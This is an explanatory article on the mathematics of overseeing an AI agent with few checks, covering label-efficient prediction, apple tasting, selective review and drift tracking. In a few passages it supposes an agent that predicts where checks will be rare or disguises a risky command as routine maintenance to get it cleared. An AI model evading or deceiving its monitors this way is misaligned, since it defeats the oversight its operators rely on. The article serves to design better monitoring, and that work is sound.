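Adding rules requires few extra checks, because each check tests every rule at once. Going from 100 rules to 10,000 only doubles the number of checks. For this reason, *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (2025) uses a fixed collection of predictors to learn from extremely few labels. Halving ε quadruples the number of checks, and so does doubling the largest possible loss while keeping ε the same. If approving a bad action incurs a loss of 9 instead of 1, an excess loss of 0.05 per action takes 81 times as many checks, or about 300,000.

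Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that no algorithm can improve on the general form of the bound, so a cleverer one could not need far fewer checks. Their simplest proof uses two rules, "always approve" and "always block", and an agent whose actions are bad slightly more or slightly less than half the time. If the rate differs from one half by 1/(4√m), an overseer with m checks wrongly guesses which side of one half it is on at least 28% of the time. Each wrong guess adds 1/(2√m) to the expected loss, so regret is at least 0.14T/√m. With N rules, the unavoidable regret is of order T√(ln N/m), the same form as the upper bound.

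The constants in the two bounds are much further apart. For two rules and ε = 0.05, the lower bound shows only that an overseer needs at least 8 checks, while the upper bound, 2 ln N/ε², gives about 550. The upper bound is always enough, but many overseers could probably manage with fewer checks.

It is also a rule about averages. An overseer who runs an agent once might be unlucky, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that a bound on expected regret doesn't exclude enormous fluctuations around it. They prove a second bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

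regret ≤ 2T√(ln N/m) + 6T√(ln(4N/δ)/m).

With 100 rules, this formula requires about 200,000 checks, instead of 3,700, for an overseer to be 95% sure that the excess loss is below 0.05. Most of the difference probably comes from loose constants in the proof, but the theorem gives no lower number for an overseer who needs a guarantee for a single run.

### Rare errors are easier

The 2 ln N/ε² rule is nearly useless for an agent that is already fairly reliable. Suppose one in a thousand of the agent's actions is bad. An overseer who approves everything makes 1,000 errors in a million actions, while the guarantee with ε = 0.05 would allow 51,000. Lowering ε to 0.001 would require 9.2 million checks, which is more than there are actions.

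The 1/ε² estimate is pessimistic in this case. Its worst case comes from prediction rules that are wrong about half the time, which makes them hard to tell apart. If one rule is perfect, the number of checks grows with 1/ε instead, and Helmbold and Panizza's bound gives about 130 checks for a mistake rate ε of 0.05 and about 6,600 for 0.001.

Between these extremes, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a regret bound of order

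√(T L* ln(NT)/m) + T ln(NT)/m

where L* is the total loss of the best rule. If L* is 1,000, then 10,000 checks give a regret of roughly 3,200, ignoring constants, about a tenth of the general bound. That is still three times the loss from approving everything, so at this bad rate even 10,000 checks don't guarantee that learning is worth the trouble.

Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, replace L* with Q*, the sum of the squared differences between the best rule's loss in each round and its average loss. A problem then counts as easy if the best rule's loss is steady, even if that loss is high. Their regret is of order √(Q*T ln N/m). If both Q* and the number of checks are about √T, regret falls from order T^(3/4) to order √T. But their proof limits the learning rate to 1/(162N), and with 100 rules and 10,000 checks, this limit alone raises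 the bound to about 30 million errors in a million actions. The result shows what is possible in very long runs, but an overseer can't use it to plan a review team.

### How few checks are enough in the long run

If the overseer only wants average regret to shrink toward zero eventually, they need very few checks. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* proves that, over T actions, a number of order (ln T)(ln ln T)² is enough, and the textbook lowers this to any number that grows faster than (log T)(log log T). Ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 95 checks in a million actions and about 300 in a trillion.

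When the overseer knows the horizon, expected regret per action shrinks as long as the number of checks keeps growing, however slowly. The logarithm arises because the overseer doesn't know when the run will end and wants average regret to vanish with probability one, not only in expectation. The overseer divides the run into stretches, each twice as long as the last, and resets the weights to equal at the start of each. A million actions make about twenty stretches. Each stretch needs its own checks, but the number per stretch only has to grow slowly.

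This describes the limit and is a poor guide to any particular run. For 100 rules, 95 checks give a bound on excess loss of 31 percentage points. With 300 checks over a trillion actions, the bound is still about 17 points.

### When each check has a price

A fixed budget leaves open how large the budget should be. Suppose each check costs c, in units where a wrong decision costs 1. The overseer then wants to minimize

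T√(2 ln N/m) + cm.

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = (T/c)^(2/3) × (ln N/2)^(1/3).

For a million actions, 100 rules and c = 1, the optimal number of checks is about 13,200, or 1.3% of the actions. Regret is then at most 26,400, and adding the checks gives a total of about 39,600. For any c, the regret bound at the optimum is 2c times the number of checks.

| Price of a check, c | Best number of checks | Check rate | Regret bound plus cost of checks |
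|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 284,000 | 28% | 8,500 |
| 0.1 | 61,000 | 6.1% | 18,400 |
| 1 | 13,200 | 1.3% | 39,600 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 0.28% | 85,300 |

The total isn't very sensitive to the exact number of checks. With c = 1, making half the optimal number of checks raises the total by about 11%, and making twice the optimal number raises it by about 14%. So a rough estimate of the price of a check is enough.

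The best number of checks grows like T^(2/3), so the best check rate falls as the run gets longer, from about 6% for 10,000 actions to 0.13% for a billion. Total regret, including the loss added by checks, also grows like T^(2/3). This is expected, because auditing belongs to the hard class of partial monitoring games when each check adds to the loss. Zolghadr's *Online Learning with Costly Features and Labels* likewise finds that regret rises significantly when seeing the label adds to the learner's loss, in a setting where the learner can also accept extra loss to get information before predicting.

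### Choosing which actions to check

The coin toss doesn't depend on anything the overseer knows about an action. If 99 of 100 well-tested rules agree that the action is acceptable, a check will usually confirm what the overseer already believed. Helmbold and Panizza noticed this in 1997 and improved their algorithm by checking more often when the surviving rules are evenly split.

Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, extended the idea to rules that all make errors. Let A be the share of the total weight held by rules that call the action bad. The overseer blocks the action with probability A and checks it with probability

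q = 4A(1 − A) + η/3, or 1 if this is larger than 1.

For 100 rules and a million actions, η is about 0.006. The overseer checks every action on which the weighted vote ties, 36% of those where the vote is 90 to 10, and 4% of those where it is 99 to 1. When the rules are unanimous, the overseer still checks about one action in 500. As before, it divides each observed loss by the probability of checking that action, so that actions on which the rules disagree don't count too much.

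Castro and colleagues derived this formula by working out how low the check probability can go in each round without weakening the standard regret bound. For 100 rules and a million actions, the expected regret is therefore at most about 1,520, the same bound as for an overseer who checks every action.

The overseer no longer controls the number of checks. If good rules keep disagreeing, the algorithm keeps checking, and in the worst case it checks a fixed fraction of all actions. No algorithm can avoid this, because the lower bound of order T√(ln N/m) falls to order √T only when m is proportional to T. But if one rule's expected loss is at least Δ lower than every other rule's in every round, the expected number of checks is about √T/Δ², ignoring constants and logarithms. Checks become rare in this case because the best rule gradually gets nearly all the weight, which keeps A close to 0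 or 1.

The constants are large here too. With 100 rules and Δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees fewer checks than actions only in runs longer than about 160 million actions. Simulations by Castro and colleagues gave much better results. They generated 50,000 random points between 0 and 1 and gave each a noisy label, which was more likely to be 1 above the midpoint and 0 below it. The 225 rules were cutoffs at evenly spaced positions. Noise was heavy, and in one of the two settings even the best cutoff was wrong three times in eight. Averaged over 500 runs, the selective algorithm checked at most about 8,000 points, or roughly one in six. Its regret was only slightly higher than that of an algorithm that used every label. It also checked far fewer points in the setting with less noise near the midpoint, although it was not given any information about which setting it was in.

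These labels didn't depend on the checks. An agent that can guess where the rules will agree can also guess where checks will be rare. This matters once the agent has a reason to avoid being checked.

An overseer with complete logs can also choose which actions to check long after they happened, when it may by then know which would be most informative. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide which of several language models should answer each prompt. It describes a prompt by d numerical features and assumes that the expected quality of each model's answer is a linear function of them. Every T/m rounds, the algorithm obtains ratings for the past prompt that would most reduce its uncertainty, usually one unlike those already rated. Regret is at most of order dT/√m, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better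 than order T√(d/m). If a rating covers only the model that answered, the upper bound rises by a factor of √K for K models.

So the average regret again doesn't depend on the horizon, and the number of features replaces the number of rules in the bound. Without looking back, the same algorithm could fail completely, because the prompts that arrive at the scheduled times may have nothing in common with the rest. The regular timing is safe only because Wei and colleagues assume that the quality of an answer doesn't depend on the schedule. The number of features, d, also has to be small. With 10,000 checks, the average regret is about d/100, so with 100 features the bound no longer guarantees anything.

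### Checks that reveal the right decision in time

In all of these results since Helmbold and Panizza, the overseer decides first and learns the truth afterwards. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies what changes when the check comes before the decision. The learner can make k "best-action queries", each of which reveals the best decision for one round. The paper's example is a platform that moderates posts automatically but can send a limited number to human reviewers.

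If the overseer learns the truth about every action anyway, k random queries reduce regret from order √T to order T/k once k exceeds √T. If the overseer learns only from the queries themselves, which is the more realistic case for an AI agent, regret is of order

min(T/√k, T²/k²).

The first expression is the familiar one for k checks, and the second is smaller once k exceeds T^(2/3). For a million actions, both equal 10,000 at 10,000 checks. At 100,000 checks, the first is about 3,200 and the second is 100. Russo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than these rates. With their constants and 100 rules, their bound falls below the coin-toss bound at about 21,000 checks. At 100,000 checks, it is about 920, compared with 9,600 for the coin toss.

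The gain is so large, even though queries on 10% of the actions can prevent only about 10% of the errors, because regret compares the overseer with the best fixed rule, which also makes errors on those actions. Let D be the number of errors the best rule makes that an all-knowing overseer would avoid. On the queried actions, the overseer makes about (k/T)D fewer errors than the best rule, which counts as negative regret. With full feedback, learning at rate η adds a regret of roughly ηD + (ln N)/η. If the overseer sets η = k/T, the two terms containing D cancel, leaving (T ln N)/k. A worse best rule makes learning harder, but queries also prevent more errors, which offsets the added regret. When feedback comes only from queries, the estimates are noisier by a factor of T/k, so the overseer has to learn more slowly, at η = k²/T². The remainder is then (T² ln N)/k².

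An overseer who can hold an action until the reviewer answers should therefore do so when the budget for checks is large. With fewer than about T^(2/3) checks, holding actions doesn't improve the rate at which regret grows, although it is still worth stopping individual bad actions.

### The best rule may be a bad one

These guarantees limit the overseer's excess loss relative to the best fixed rule in the reference set, so its total loss also includes that rule's own errors. If every rule approves a certain kind of harmful action, the overseer will approve it too, and doing so will add nothing to its regret.

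Selective sampling makes such shared blind spots harder to find. When all the rules are wrong together, they agree, so the algorithm of Castro and colleagues rarely checks the action. In the running example, it would check about one in 500 of these actions, whereas a coin toss with a budget of 10,000 checks would check one in 100. The regret bound still holds, because no rule in the set would have done better.

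One remedy is to include more rules, and more varied ones, since the required number of checks grows only with the logarithm of N. But someone has to write or train those rules, and at least one has to be good. The best *fixed* rule may also be poor because the agent changed halfway through the run, and one rule would have worked before the change and another after it. The regret bound still holds in that case, but a comparison with the best fixed rule is much less useful.

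An overseer can use random checks to estimate how good the best rule is. If a rule gets 3% of the actions wrong, 3,700 random checks will usually put its error rate between about 2.5% and 3.5%, as long as the agent isn't reacting to them. If even the best rule turns out to be wrong too often, the overseer should write better rules, because more checks can only bring the overseer's decisions closer to that rule's.

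## When only some decisions reveal whether they were right: apple tasting

In label-efficient prediction, the overseer decides what to do with an action and separately decides whether to check it. In practice the two are often the same decision. A grocer can find out whether an apple is rotten only by biting it, and then can't sell it. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) models this as one-sided feedback. The learner looks at each item and predicts 0 or 1. It learns the true answer only if it predicts 1, but a wrong prediction counts as a mistake either way.

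An overseer faces this problem when it sees what approved actions do but never learns whether the blocked ones were harmless. Approving an action is like tasting an apple, because only then does the overseer find out whether its decision was right. It can therefore become too strict without noticing. A bank has the same problem with loans, since it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

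The roles switch when an automated filter flags suspicious actions for a reviewer and lets everything else go ahead unexamined. Flagging is then the equivalent of biting the apple, and the filter can become too lenient without anyone noticing. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) give the example of a credit card company, which learns right away whether a transaction is fraudulent only if it investigates. For the filter, a miss is a bad action that it clears, and a false alarm is an acceptable action that it flags.

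In apple tasting, flagging a bad action counts as correct, on the assumption that the reviewer can still stop the action. This is why apple tasting is in the easy class of partial monitoring games, with regret of order √T.

### How a filter stays wrong

Suppose a filter flags every deletion and clears everything else. After each review, it updates its estimate of how risky each type of action is. Its starting data contained no bad changes to access permissions, so it estimates their bad rate at zero, when the true rate is 20%.

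| Type of action | Actions | Truly bad | Reviewed | Bad actions on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 20,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Permission changes | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 970,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The records show 3,000 bad actions, all caught by the filter, but it actually caught only 60% of the bad actions. Running the agent for longer doesn't help, because the estimate for permission changes stays at zero as long as nobody reviews one. Nor does retraining the filter on the reviewed cases, since they are all deletions. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* (2026) identifies this as the basic difficulty of one-sided feedback, where the model can stay biased because nothing corrects a wrong rejection.

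If a reviewer also checks a random 1% of the cleared actions, they find the first bad permission change after an average of 50,000 actions. By then the reviewer has checked about 500 actions, only about five of which were permission changes, and an average of 99 bad permission changes have gone undetected. If the overseer then starts flagging all permission changes, the total missed stays at about 99 instead of reaching 2,000.

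### How much random review to add

Helmbold and colleagues found a general way to set the random review rate. It starts from any deterministic learner designed for full checking. Suppose that one of the rules under consideration is perfect, and that with full checking the learner would raise at most a false alarms and make at most b misses. The conversion, as Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, set it out, works like this:

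1. If the learner says "flag", flag the action.
2. If it says "clear", flag the action anyway with probability q = √(b/T).
3. Show the learner only the reviewed actions, as if the others had never happened.

The learner's guarantee holds for any sequence of actions, including the sequence of reviewed ones, so random reviews can catch it in at most b misses over the whole run. Before each of those catches, the filter makes an average of 1/q − 1 misses that nobody sees. The unseen misses therefore come to less than b/q on average. Random reviews of acceptable actions add at most qT false alarms. The sum of b/q and qT is smallest at q = √(b/T), so

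expected mistakes ≤ a + 2√(bT).

With 1,000 rules, following the majority of those not yet ruled out leads to at most nine mistakes when every decision is checked, so a and b are each at most nine.

| Actions T | Random review rate | Random reviews, at most | Bound on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 300 | about 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | about 60,000 |

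So for a million actions, one-sided feedback raises the bound from nine mistakes to 6,000, about half of them misses and half unnecessary reviews. An overseer will usually care more about the misses. If a miss does M times as much harm as an unnecessary review, the same reasoning gives q = √(Mb/T), which is 0.9% when M = 9.

For an overseer who learns only from approved actions, step 2 means approving up to 3,000 actions that the learner would block. Many of those will be bad, so this is sensible only if the overseer can run them somewhere harmless, such as an isolated copy of the system.

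### Three possible rates when one rule is perfect

Raman and colleagues found that the smallest number of mistakes any method could make depends on two properties of the set of rules.

One is the Littlestone dimension, L, which also applies to full feedback. It is defined using an imaginary opponent who presents actions one at a time and reveals after each whether it was bad. The opponent can present an action only if some rule that fits all the earlier answers calls it bad and another such rule calls it acceptable. L is the largest number of actions the opponent can be sure of presenting, whichever answers come up. With full feedback and a rule that is always right, L is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

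Suppose an agent has infinitely many action types, exactly one of which is always bad. The possible rules are "flag only type 1", "flag only type 2" and so on. If the opponent asks about type 1, the answer "bad" would leave only one possible rule, so L = 1. The set of rules in which exactly one type is acceptable also has L = 1.

With one-sided feedback, if exactly one type is acceptable, the filter can flag everything until a review finds that type, making one false alarm and no misses. If exactly one type is bad, flagging everything could produce a million false alarms, and flagging nothing would miss the bad type every time.

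The effective width, W, captures this difference. Suppose the opponent stops as soon as the answer "bad" has come up w times. W is the smallest w for which there is a limit on how many actions the opponent can present. When only one type is bad, the opponent can answer "acceptable" for type 1, type 2 and so on indefinitely, and each of them could have been the bad one, so there is no limit at w = 1. At w = 2 the opponent would have to continue after the first "bad", but it can't, because that answer identifies the bad type and fixes every later answer. So W = 2. When only one type is acceptable, the first "acceptable" fixes every later answer in the same way, so W = 1.

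| Effective width | Worst-case expected mistakes | Random review of cleared actions |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | constant | none |
| W finite but above 1 | order √T | √((W − 1)/T) |
| W infinite | order T | no rate is enough |

For the single bad type and a million actions, the random review rate is 0.1%, and the best possible method makes between 125 and about 2,000 mistakes in the worst case. The proof of the lower limit shows why no filter can do better. The opponent presents each of 1,000 types 1,000 times in a row. If the filter is likely to review a type at least once, the opponent makes that type acceptable, so the review is unnecessary. If not, the opponent makes it the bad type, and the filter probably misses all 1,000 bad actions. The filter can avoid those misses only by reviewing nearly every type at least once.

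W is infinite exactly when L is. Both are infinite if, for example, any combination of types from an endless list could be bad, so that reviewing one type reveals nothing about the next.

Any finite list of rules has W = 1. The overseer can flag an action whenever any remaining rule classifies it as bad. If a perfect rule is on the list, this filter never misses a bad action, and every false alarm eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 rules, that means at most 999 false alarms in a run of any length, without any random review, well below the conversion's bound of 6,000. Over a million actions, the conversion's bound is smaller only for lists of more than about 7,000 rules. But the guarantee of no misses depends on having a perfect rule. If the right rule for permission changes isn't on the list, the filter makes the same mistake forever.

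### Learning without random reviews

The conversion decides at random whether to review each cleared action, but a fixed schedule can also work when one rule is perfect. For the case of a single bad type, Raman and colleagues give a method that lets 1,000 actions of a type through and then reviews the next one. One review is enough to show whether a type is bad, so in a million actions the filter makes at most 1,000 of these reviews and at most 1,000 misses.

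*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) generalizes apple tasting, starting from a different problem. The learner predicts a set of outcomes that could come next, such as the places a car could move to. The prediction is right if the set contains what happens and nothing that the true rule excludes. A learner that includes impossible movements is wrong but never finds out, because those movements don't occur. A miss in apple tasting goes unnoticed in the same way. Kosoy proves that every apple tasting problem can be translated into a problem of this form with the same worst-case number of mistakes for deterministic learners.

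When applied to a filter, one of Kosoy's algorithms increases a rule's weight each time the filter clears an action that the rule classifies as bad. Eventually the ignored rules have enough weight for the filter to flag an action, and the review eliminates every rule that was wrong about it. For 1,000 rules and a million actions, each increase is about 0.2%, and the bound is about 7,400 mistakes, which is only slightly worse than random review.

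The gap between randomized and deterministic learners is much larger when no rule is perfect. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that if the best rule makes k errors over T actions, then for a difficult set of rules a randomized learner makes about k + √T mistakes and a deterministic one about √(kT), ignoring constants and logarithms. For k = 1,000 and a million actions, these formulas give 2,000 and 31,600 mistakes.

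### When every rule makes mistakes

Without a perfect rule, the overseer can't eliminate a rule for one error, so it has to weight the rules instead. Raman and colleagues' algorithm for N rules flags each action with probability

(1 − η)v + η, where η = √(ln N/(2T))

and v is the weighted share of rules that call the action bad. After a review, it updates the weights by importance weighting. Regret is at most 3√(T ln N). For 1,000 rules and a million actions, the bound is about 7,900, roughly four times the bound for an overseer who checks everything.

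Even when all the rules agree that an action is acceptable, the filter sends it to review with probability η, which is 0.19% here. That adds at most about 1,860 random reviews in a million actions. The total number of reviews can be far larger, because the filter also sends actions that the rules flag. If the rules are evenly split, half of all actions go to a reviewer. This is how regret can stay at order √T, which in label-efficient prediction requires an overseer to check a fixed fraction of all actions.

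For infinite sets of rules, regret is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T), so the Littlestone dimension L alone determines the rate, up to a logarithmic factor, and effective width no longer matters. In the example where exactly one type is acceptable, the filter needed only one false alarm because a single review could prove a rule right. A single review can't prove that if the best rule is sometimes wrong.

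These review rates are enough for the filter to perform about as well as the best rule, but they give little information about how many bad actions get through. Even if all 1,860 random reviews find nothing wrong, the 95% bound allows about 1,600 misses in a million.

### Reviewing where the prediction is uncertain

A filter can use its reviews better if it estimates the probability that each action is bad from features of that action. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* presents two ways to do this. Both start from the probability at which flagging and clearing have the same expected loss:

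α = (loss from a false alarm) / (loss from a false alarm + loss from a miss − loss from flagging a bad action).

If every review incurs a loss of 0.3 and a miss incurs a loss of 9, α is 1/30, which is also the border between approving and inspecting in the partial monitoring game.

The first algorithm, LogCBPSide-AT, puts a confidence interval around its estimate and flags the action if the interval contains α. Otherwise it decides by the estimate alone. It makes no random reviews, and it stops reviewing a kind of action once the whole interval is below α. Regret is of order d√T for d features, up to logarithmic factors. If every action's true probability is at least Δ away from α, regret is also of order d²(log T)²/Δ. With ten features, Δ = 0.1 and a million actions, the second bound is about 190,000 before constants, while the first is 10,000 before constants and logarithmic factors, so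 the second becomes smaller only in much longer runs.

The second algorithm, LogCB-AT, works with any model that can learn to predict probabilities, and it does choose actions for review at random. If clearing an action looks better than flagging it by a margin g, the algorithm still flags it for review with probability 1/(2 + γg), where γ is of order √T if the model learns quickly. With γ = 1,000, the chance of review is 8% at a margin of 0.01, 1% at 0.1 and 0.2% at 0.5. It never falls below about 0.1%, because losses lie between 0 and 1 and the margin therefore can't exceed 1.

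This minimum matters if the agent changes. Both regret bounds assume that the same features always imply the same probability of a bad action. If permission changes were safe at first and became dangerous later, LogCBPSide-AT might already have stopped reviewing them, while LogCB-AT would still sample a few.

Grant and Leslie use Thompson sampling, which draws one set of parameters at random from the filter's current posterior distribution and decides whether to flag an action as if those parameters were correct. The chance of flagging an action therefore equals the posterior probability that flagging is the better choice. Average regret is of order √(dT log T), and practical versions did better than earlier methods in simulations. Here too, the review rate for a kind of action that appears safe can fall toward zero.

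An overseer with a batch of actions waiting for approval can also choose the order in which to look at them. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, show that with a perfect rule, the number of mistakes over n actions can then be constant, growing but at most log n, about √n, or linear. The VC dimension replaces the Littlestone dimension. It is the largest number of actions for which the rules produce every possible combination of verdicts, and it can be finite when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, so some problems are learnable only if the overseer controls the order. Choosing the order doesn't make it much easier to find a single bad type among many, and the rate for that problem stays at about √n.

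The paper's main algorithm, Prune-and-Eat, repeatedly reviews the action that the most surviving rules classify as bad. It also discards any rule that would flag fewer than about √(VC · n log n) of the remaining actions, where VC is the VC dimension of the rules and n is the total number of actions. When no rules are left, it clears the remaining actions without review. For a VC dimension of 1 and a million actions, it makes at most about 7,400 mistakes. But it discards rules that would flag fewer than about 3,700 actions, so a fault that affects 3,000 actions could go unreviewed. The mistake bound allows this because ignoring the fault adds only 3,000 mistakes.

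### When the agent disguises its actions

Everything above assumes that the filter doesn't affect how an action looks. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies applicants who change how they appear to get accepted, like job seekers who put keywords in white font on a resume. An AI agent could do something similar by describing a risky command as routine maintenance. In the paper's model, each applicant has d numerical features and can shift them by a distance of at most δ. The overseer accepts applicants whose weighted score passes a threshold, and learns how good an applicant really is only after accepting them.

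The main algorithm raises the threshold by the most that anyone could gain from a disguise. Applicants change no more than they need to, so a disguised applicant lands exactly on the threshold, and anyone strictly above it must be honest. The algorithm learns only from these honest applicants, because including the others would permanently bias its estimates if a constant fraction of applicants used disguises.

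This wastes most of the data. With ten features spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and δ = 0.5, only about 6% of applicants provide honest data, wherever the overseer puts the threshold. Regret is still of order √T, but the constant grows exponentially with the number of features. In this example, the bound on regret over a million applicants is about ten million, which is too large to be useful.

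A simpler method accepts everyone during an opening phase, when nobody has a reason to use a disguise, and then fixes its rule. Its regret is of order d·T^(2/3), or about 100,000 here. The length of the opening phase grows like T^(2/3), so ignoring constants, it covers about 1% of a million applicants. For an AI agent, this method would require approving every action in that phase, including the bad ones. If an adversary chooses the applicants, the best regret rate Harris and colleagues obtain is T^((d+1)/(d+2)), or about 316,000 for ten features.

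An overseer who reviews only the actions a filter flags has the opposite problem. The agent wants its actions cleared, so every successful disguise is among the cleared actions, which nobody reviews. By the logic of the model, an agent would have no reason to disguise an action that the filter will flag anyway, so the flagged cases would all look honest. Random review of cleared actions would reveal the disguises and could deter the agent from using them.

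## When the agent's behavior changes: tracking and detecting drift with few checks

Suppose an agent's model is updated halfway through a million-action run. One rule classifies every action correctly before the update but gets one in five wrong afterward. Another gets one in five wrong before the update and none afterward. Each rule makes 100,000 errors over the whole run, so an overseer with zero regret against the best fixed rule may also make 100,000 errors. Switching from the first rule to the second at the update would have avoided all of them.

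An overseer can deal with this in two ways. It can keep learning throughout the run and aim to do as well as the best sequence of rules, or it can settle on a rule, watch for signs that the agent has changed, and start learning again when they appear.

### Regret that comes due later

An overseer may not be able to finish learning during a supervised training period, even with a regret bound. The bound limits total regret over the whole run, so it guarantees little regret later only if the overseer has already incurred most of the permitted total in training.

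Nobody can tell when the allowance is used up. The overseer would have to know the exact worst case, which the proved bounds only approximate, and find every kind of mistake that is still possible. Low regret so far doesn't rule out frequent mistakes later. With 100 rules and 10,000 checks spread over a million actions, the bound on regret is about 30,300. If regret is 5,000 after 900,000 actions, the bound still allows another 25,300 in the last 100,000, or about one mistake in every four actions.

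The agent can incur this unused regret at any time after deployment, for example when it gets a new kind of task. The overseer then needs to make more checks and corrections, and human reviewers may be far too slow to do so if the agent works much faster than they do. Every machine learning system has this weakness, so a developer who pauses to collect more feedback may not fall far behind competitors. The bound holds for any sequence of actions, including one where the tasks change, but only while the checks continue, so it no longer limits regret if they end at deployment.

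### The price of S changes

To get a guarantee that is useful after a change, the overseer can compete with a more demanding set of reference rules. A switching sequence follows one of the N original rules at a time and changes to another at most S times. György, Linder and Lugosi (2012), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, call such sequences "meta experts" and treat each one as a rule in its own right. The bound for label-efficient prediction depends only on how many reference rules there are, so the overseer just has to count the switching sequences:

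1. A sequence with S changes has S + 1 stretches, and each can use any of the N rules. That gives N^(S+1) choices.
2. The S changes can fall at any of T − 1 moments. The number of ways to place them is at most (eT/S)^S, where e is about 2.718.
3. The logarithm of the total is therefore at most (S + 1) ln N + S ln(eT/S).

With behavior that never changes, the overseer needed 2 ln N/ε² checks to keep the average excess loss below ε. Replacing ln N with the new logarithm gives

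**m = 2[(S + 1) ln N + S ln(eT/S)]/ε².**

For 20 changes, 100 rules, a million actions and ε = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 97 and the second is 236. The overseer needs about 266,000 checks, or 27% of the actions, whereas 3,700 were enough without changes.

| Changes in 1,000,000 actions | Checks needed | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,700 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 19,200 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 75,000 | 7.5% |
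| 20 | 266,000 | 27% |
| 100 | 1,190,000 | more than there are |

An overseer who makes only 10,000 checks can still run the algorithm, but with 20 changes the bound on excess loss is 26 percentage points instead of 3.

Most of the extra checks are needed because the overseer doesn't know when the changes happen. If the overseer knows the times, perhaps because each change follows a logged model update, the second term disappears and about 77,000 checks are enough, the same as starting over 21 times with 3,700 checks each. Recording when the agent's model, tools or instructions change could therefore save a lot of review, provided those changes cause the drift.

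If the agent never changes, the check rate can fall as the run gets longer. If it changes once every L actions on average, the required rate is roughly 2 ln(eNL)/(ε²L). This doesn't depend on the run length T, so the overseer can check less often only if the agent is more stable. With the same N and ε, the rate is 26% for one change per 50,000 actions, 1.6% for one per million and 0.17% for one per ten million.

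These figures are worst-case upper bounds and are pessimistic when good rules are available. If some switching sequence is never wrong, Helmbold and Panizza's bound for a perfect rule applies. In their model, where a check can also stop a bad action, about 9,500 checks would keep mistakes below 5% in the example with 20 changes, which is about 70 times as many as for a perfect rule that never changes.

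### Following the best sequence in practice

The example has about 10^144 switching sequences, so the overseer can't keep a weight for each. A standard shortcut called fixed share needs only N weights, one for each rule. After each action, the algorithm takes a fraction S/T of every rule's weight and divides the amount taken equally among all the rules.

The sharing step prevents any rule's weight from falling so low that it can't recover. With 20 changes in a million actions, each rule loses 0.002% of its weight every time weight is shared, and even the worst of 100 rules keeps about one five-millionth of the total. At the learning rate that fits the bound, a rule loses about 5% of its weight for each error a check reveals. A rule that has just become perfect therefore overtakes the rule that had the most weight after checks have revealed about 310 of that rule's errors. If that rule is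 now wrong about one action in five and the overseer checks 27% of all actions, this takes about 5,800 actions. Without sharing, the new rule would first have to make up for all its errors since the start of the run.

György and colleagues give a more general method that turns any algorithm that does well against fixed rules into one that does well against switching sequences. It runs copies of the algorithm that start at different moments and combines their decisions. Running a copy from every possible starting moment would make the computing time grow with T², so the method can leave most of them out, though this raises regret somewhat. They assume the learner sees every loss, so an overseer would have to add random checks and importance weighting.

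Adaptive regret is the largest regret over any unbroken stretch of the run, measured against the best fixed rule for that stretch. If it is at most A, regret against any sequence of rules that changes S times is at most (S + 1)A. Adaptive regret also limits how much regret can build up in any one stretch, because good performance early in the run doesn't raise the bound for later stretches.

In general, no algorithm lets an overseer match a sequence of rules that can switch at every action. Such a sequence can be right on every action, as long as at least one rule is right on each.

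### Gradual drift

Many changes are gradual, and a count of switches describes them poorly. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) instead assumes that a perfect rule exists at every moment but can change over time. From one action to the next, the old and new perfect rules disagree on at most a fraction Δ of all actions, called the drift rate. The actions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

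A learner in this situation has to decide how many past actions to use. If it uses the last w, the rule may have moved by as much as wΔ since the oldest of them. A smaller w reduces this error but leaves less evidence, which adds an error of about d/w, where d is the VC dimension of the set of rules. The two errors balance when w is about √(d/Δ), which gives an error rate of about √(dΔ), ignoring logarithms.

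If d = 10 and the drift rate is one in ten million, the correct verdict changes for at most 10% of actions over a million-action run. The best window is then about 10,000 actions, and the error rate is about 0.1%. If the agent drifts 100 times faster, the window shrinks to 1,000 actions and the error rate rises to 1%. Earlier work by Helmbold and Long shows that for some common sets of rules, no learner can achieve an error rate below order √(dΔ), even with the correct verdict on every action.

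Hanneke and colleagues' main result is for linear rules, which add up an action's d features with certain weights and call it bad if the total is positive. If the actions are spread evenly over a sphere, their algorithm has, up to constant factors:

- an error rate of √(Δd log(1/δ)) at any late enough time, with probability at least 1 − δ
- T√(Δd log(1/(Δd))) expected mistakes over T actions
- T√(Δd) (log(1/(Δd)))^(3/2) expected checks.

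For the slow drift in the example, the last two formulas give about 3,700 mistakes and 51,000 checks in a million actions. The check rate equals the error rate, apart from logarithmic factors, because the algorithm works in batches of about √(d/Δ) actions and needs roughly d checks for each. During each batch, it decides using the rule it learned in the previous batch. It starts the batch by checking every action to get a rough new rule, then checks only actions close to that rule's boundary, in a band that narrows as the rule improves.

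These formulas show how the bounds grow, but an overseer can't use them to plan. With ten features, the proof requires the opening phase of each batch to last about six billion actions, and the algorithm checks all of them.

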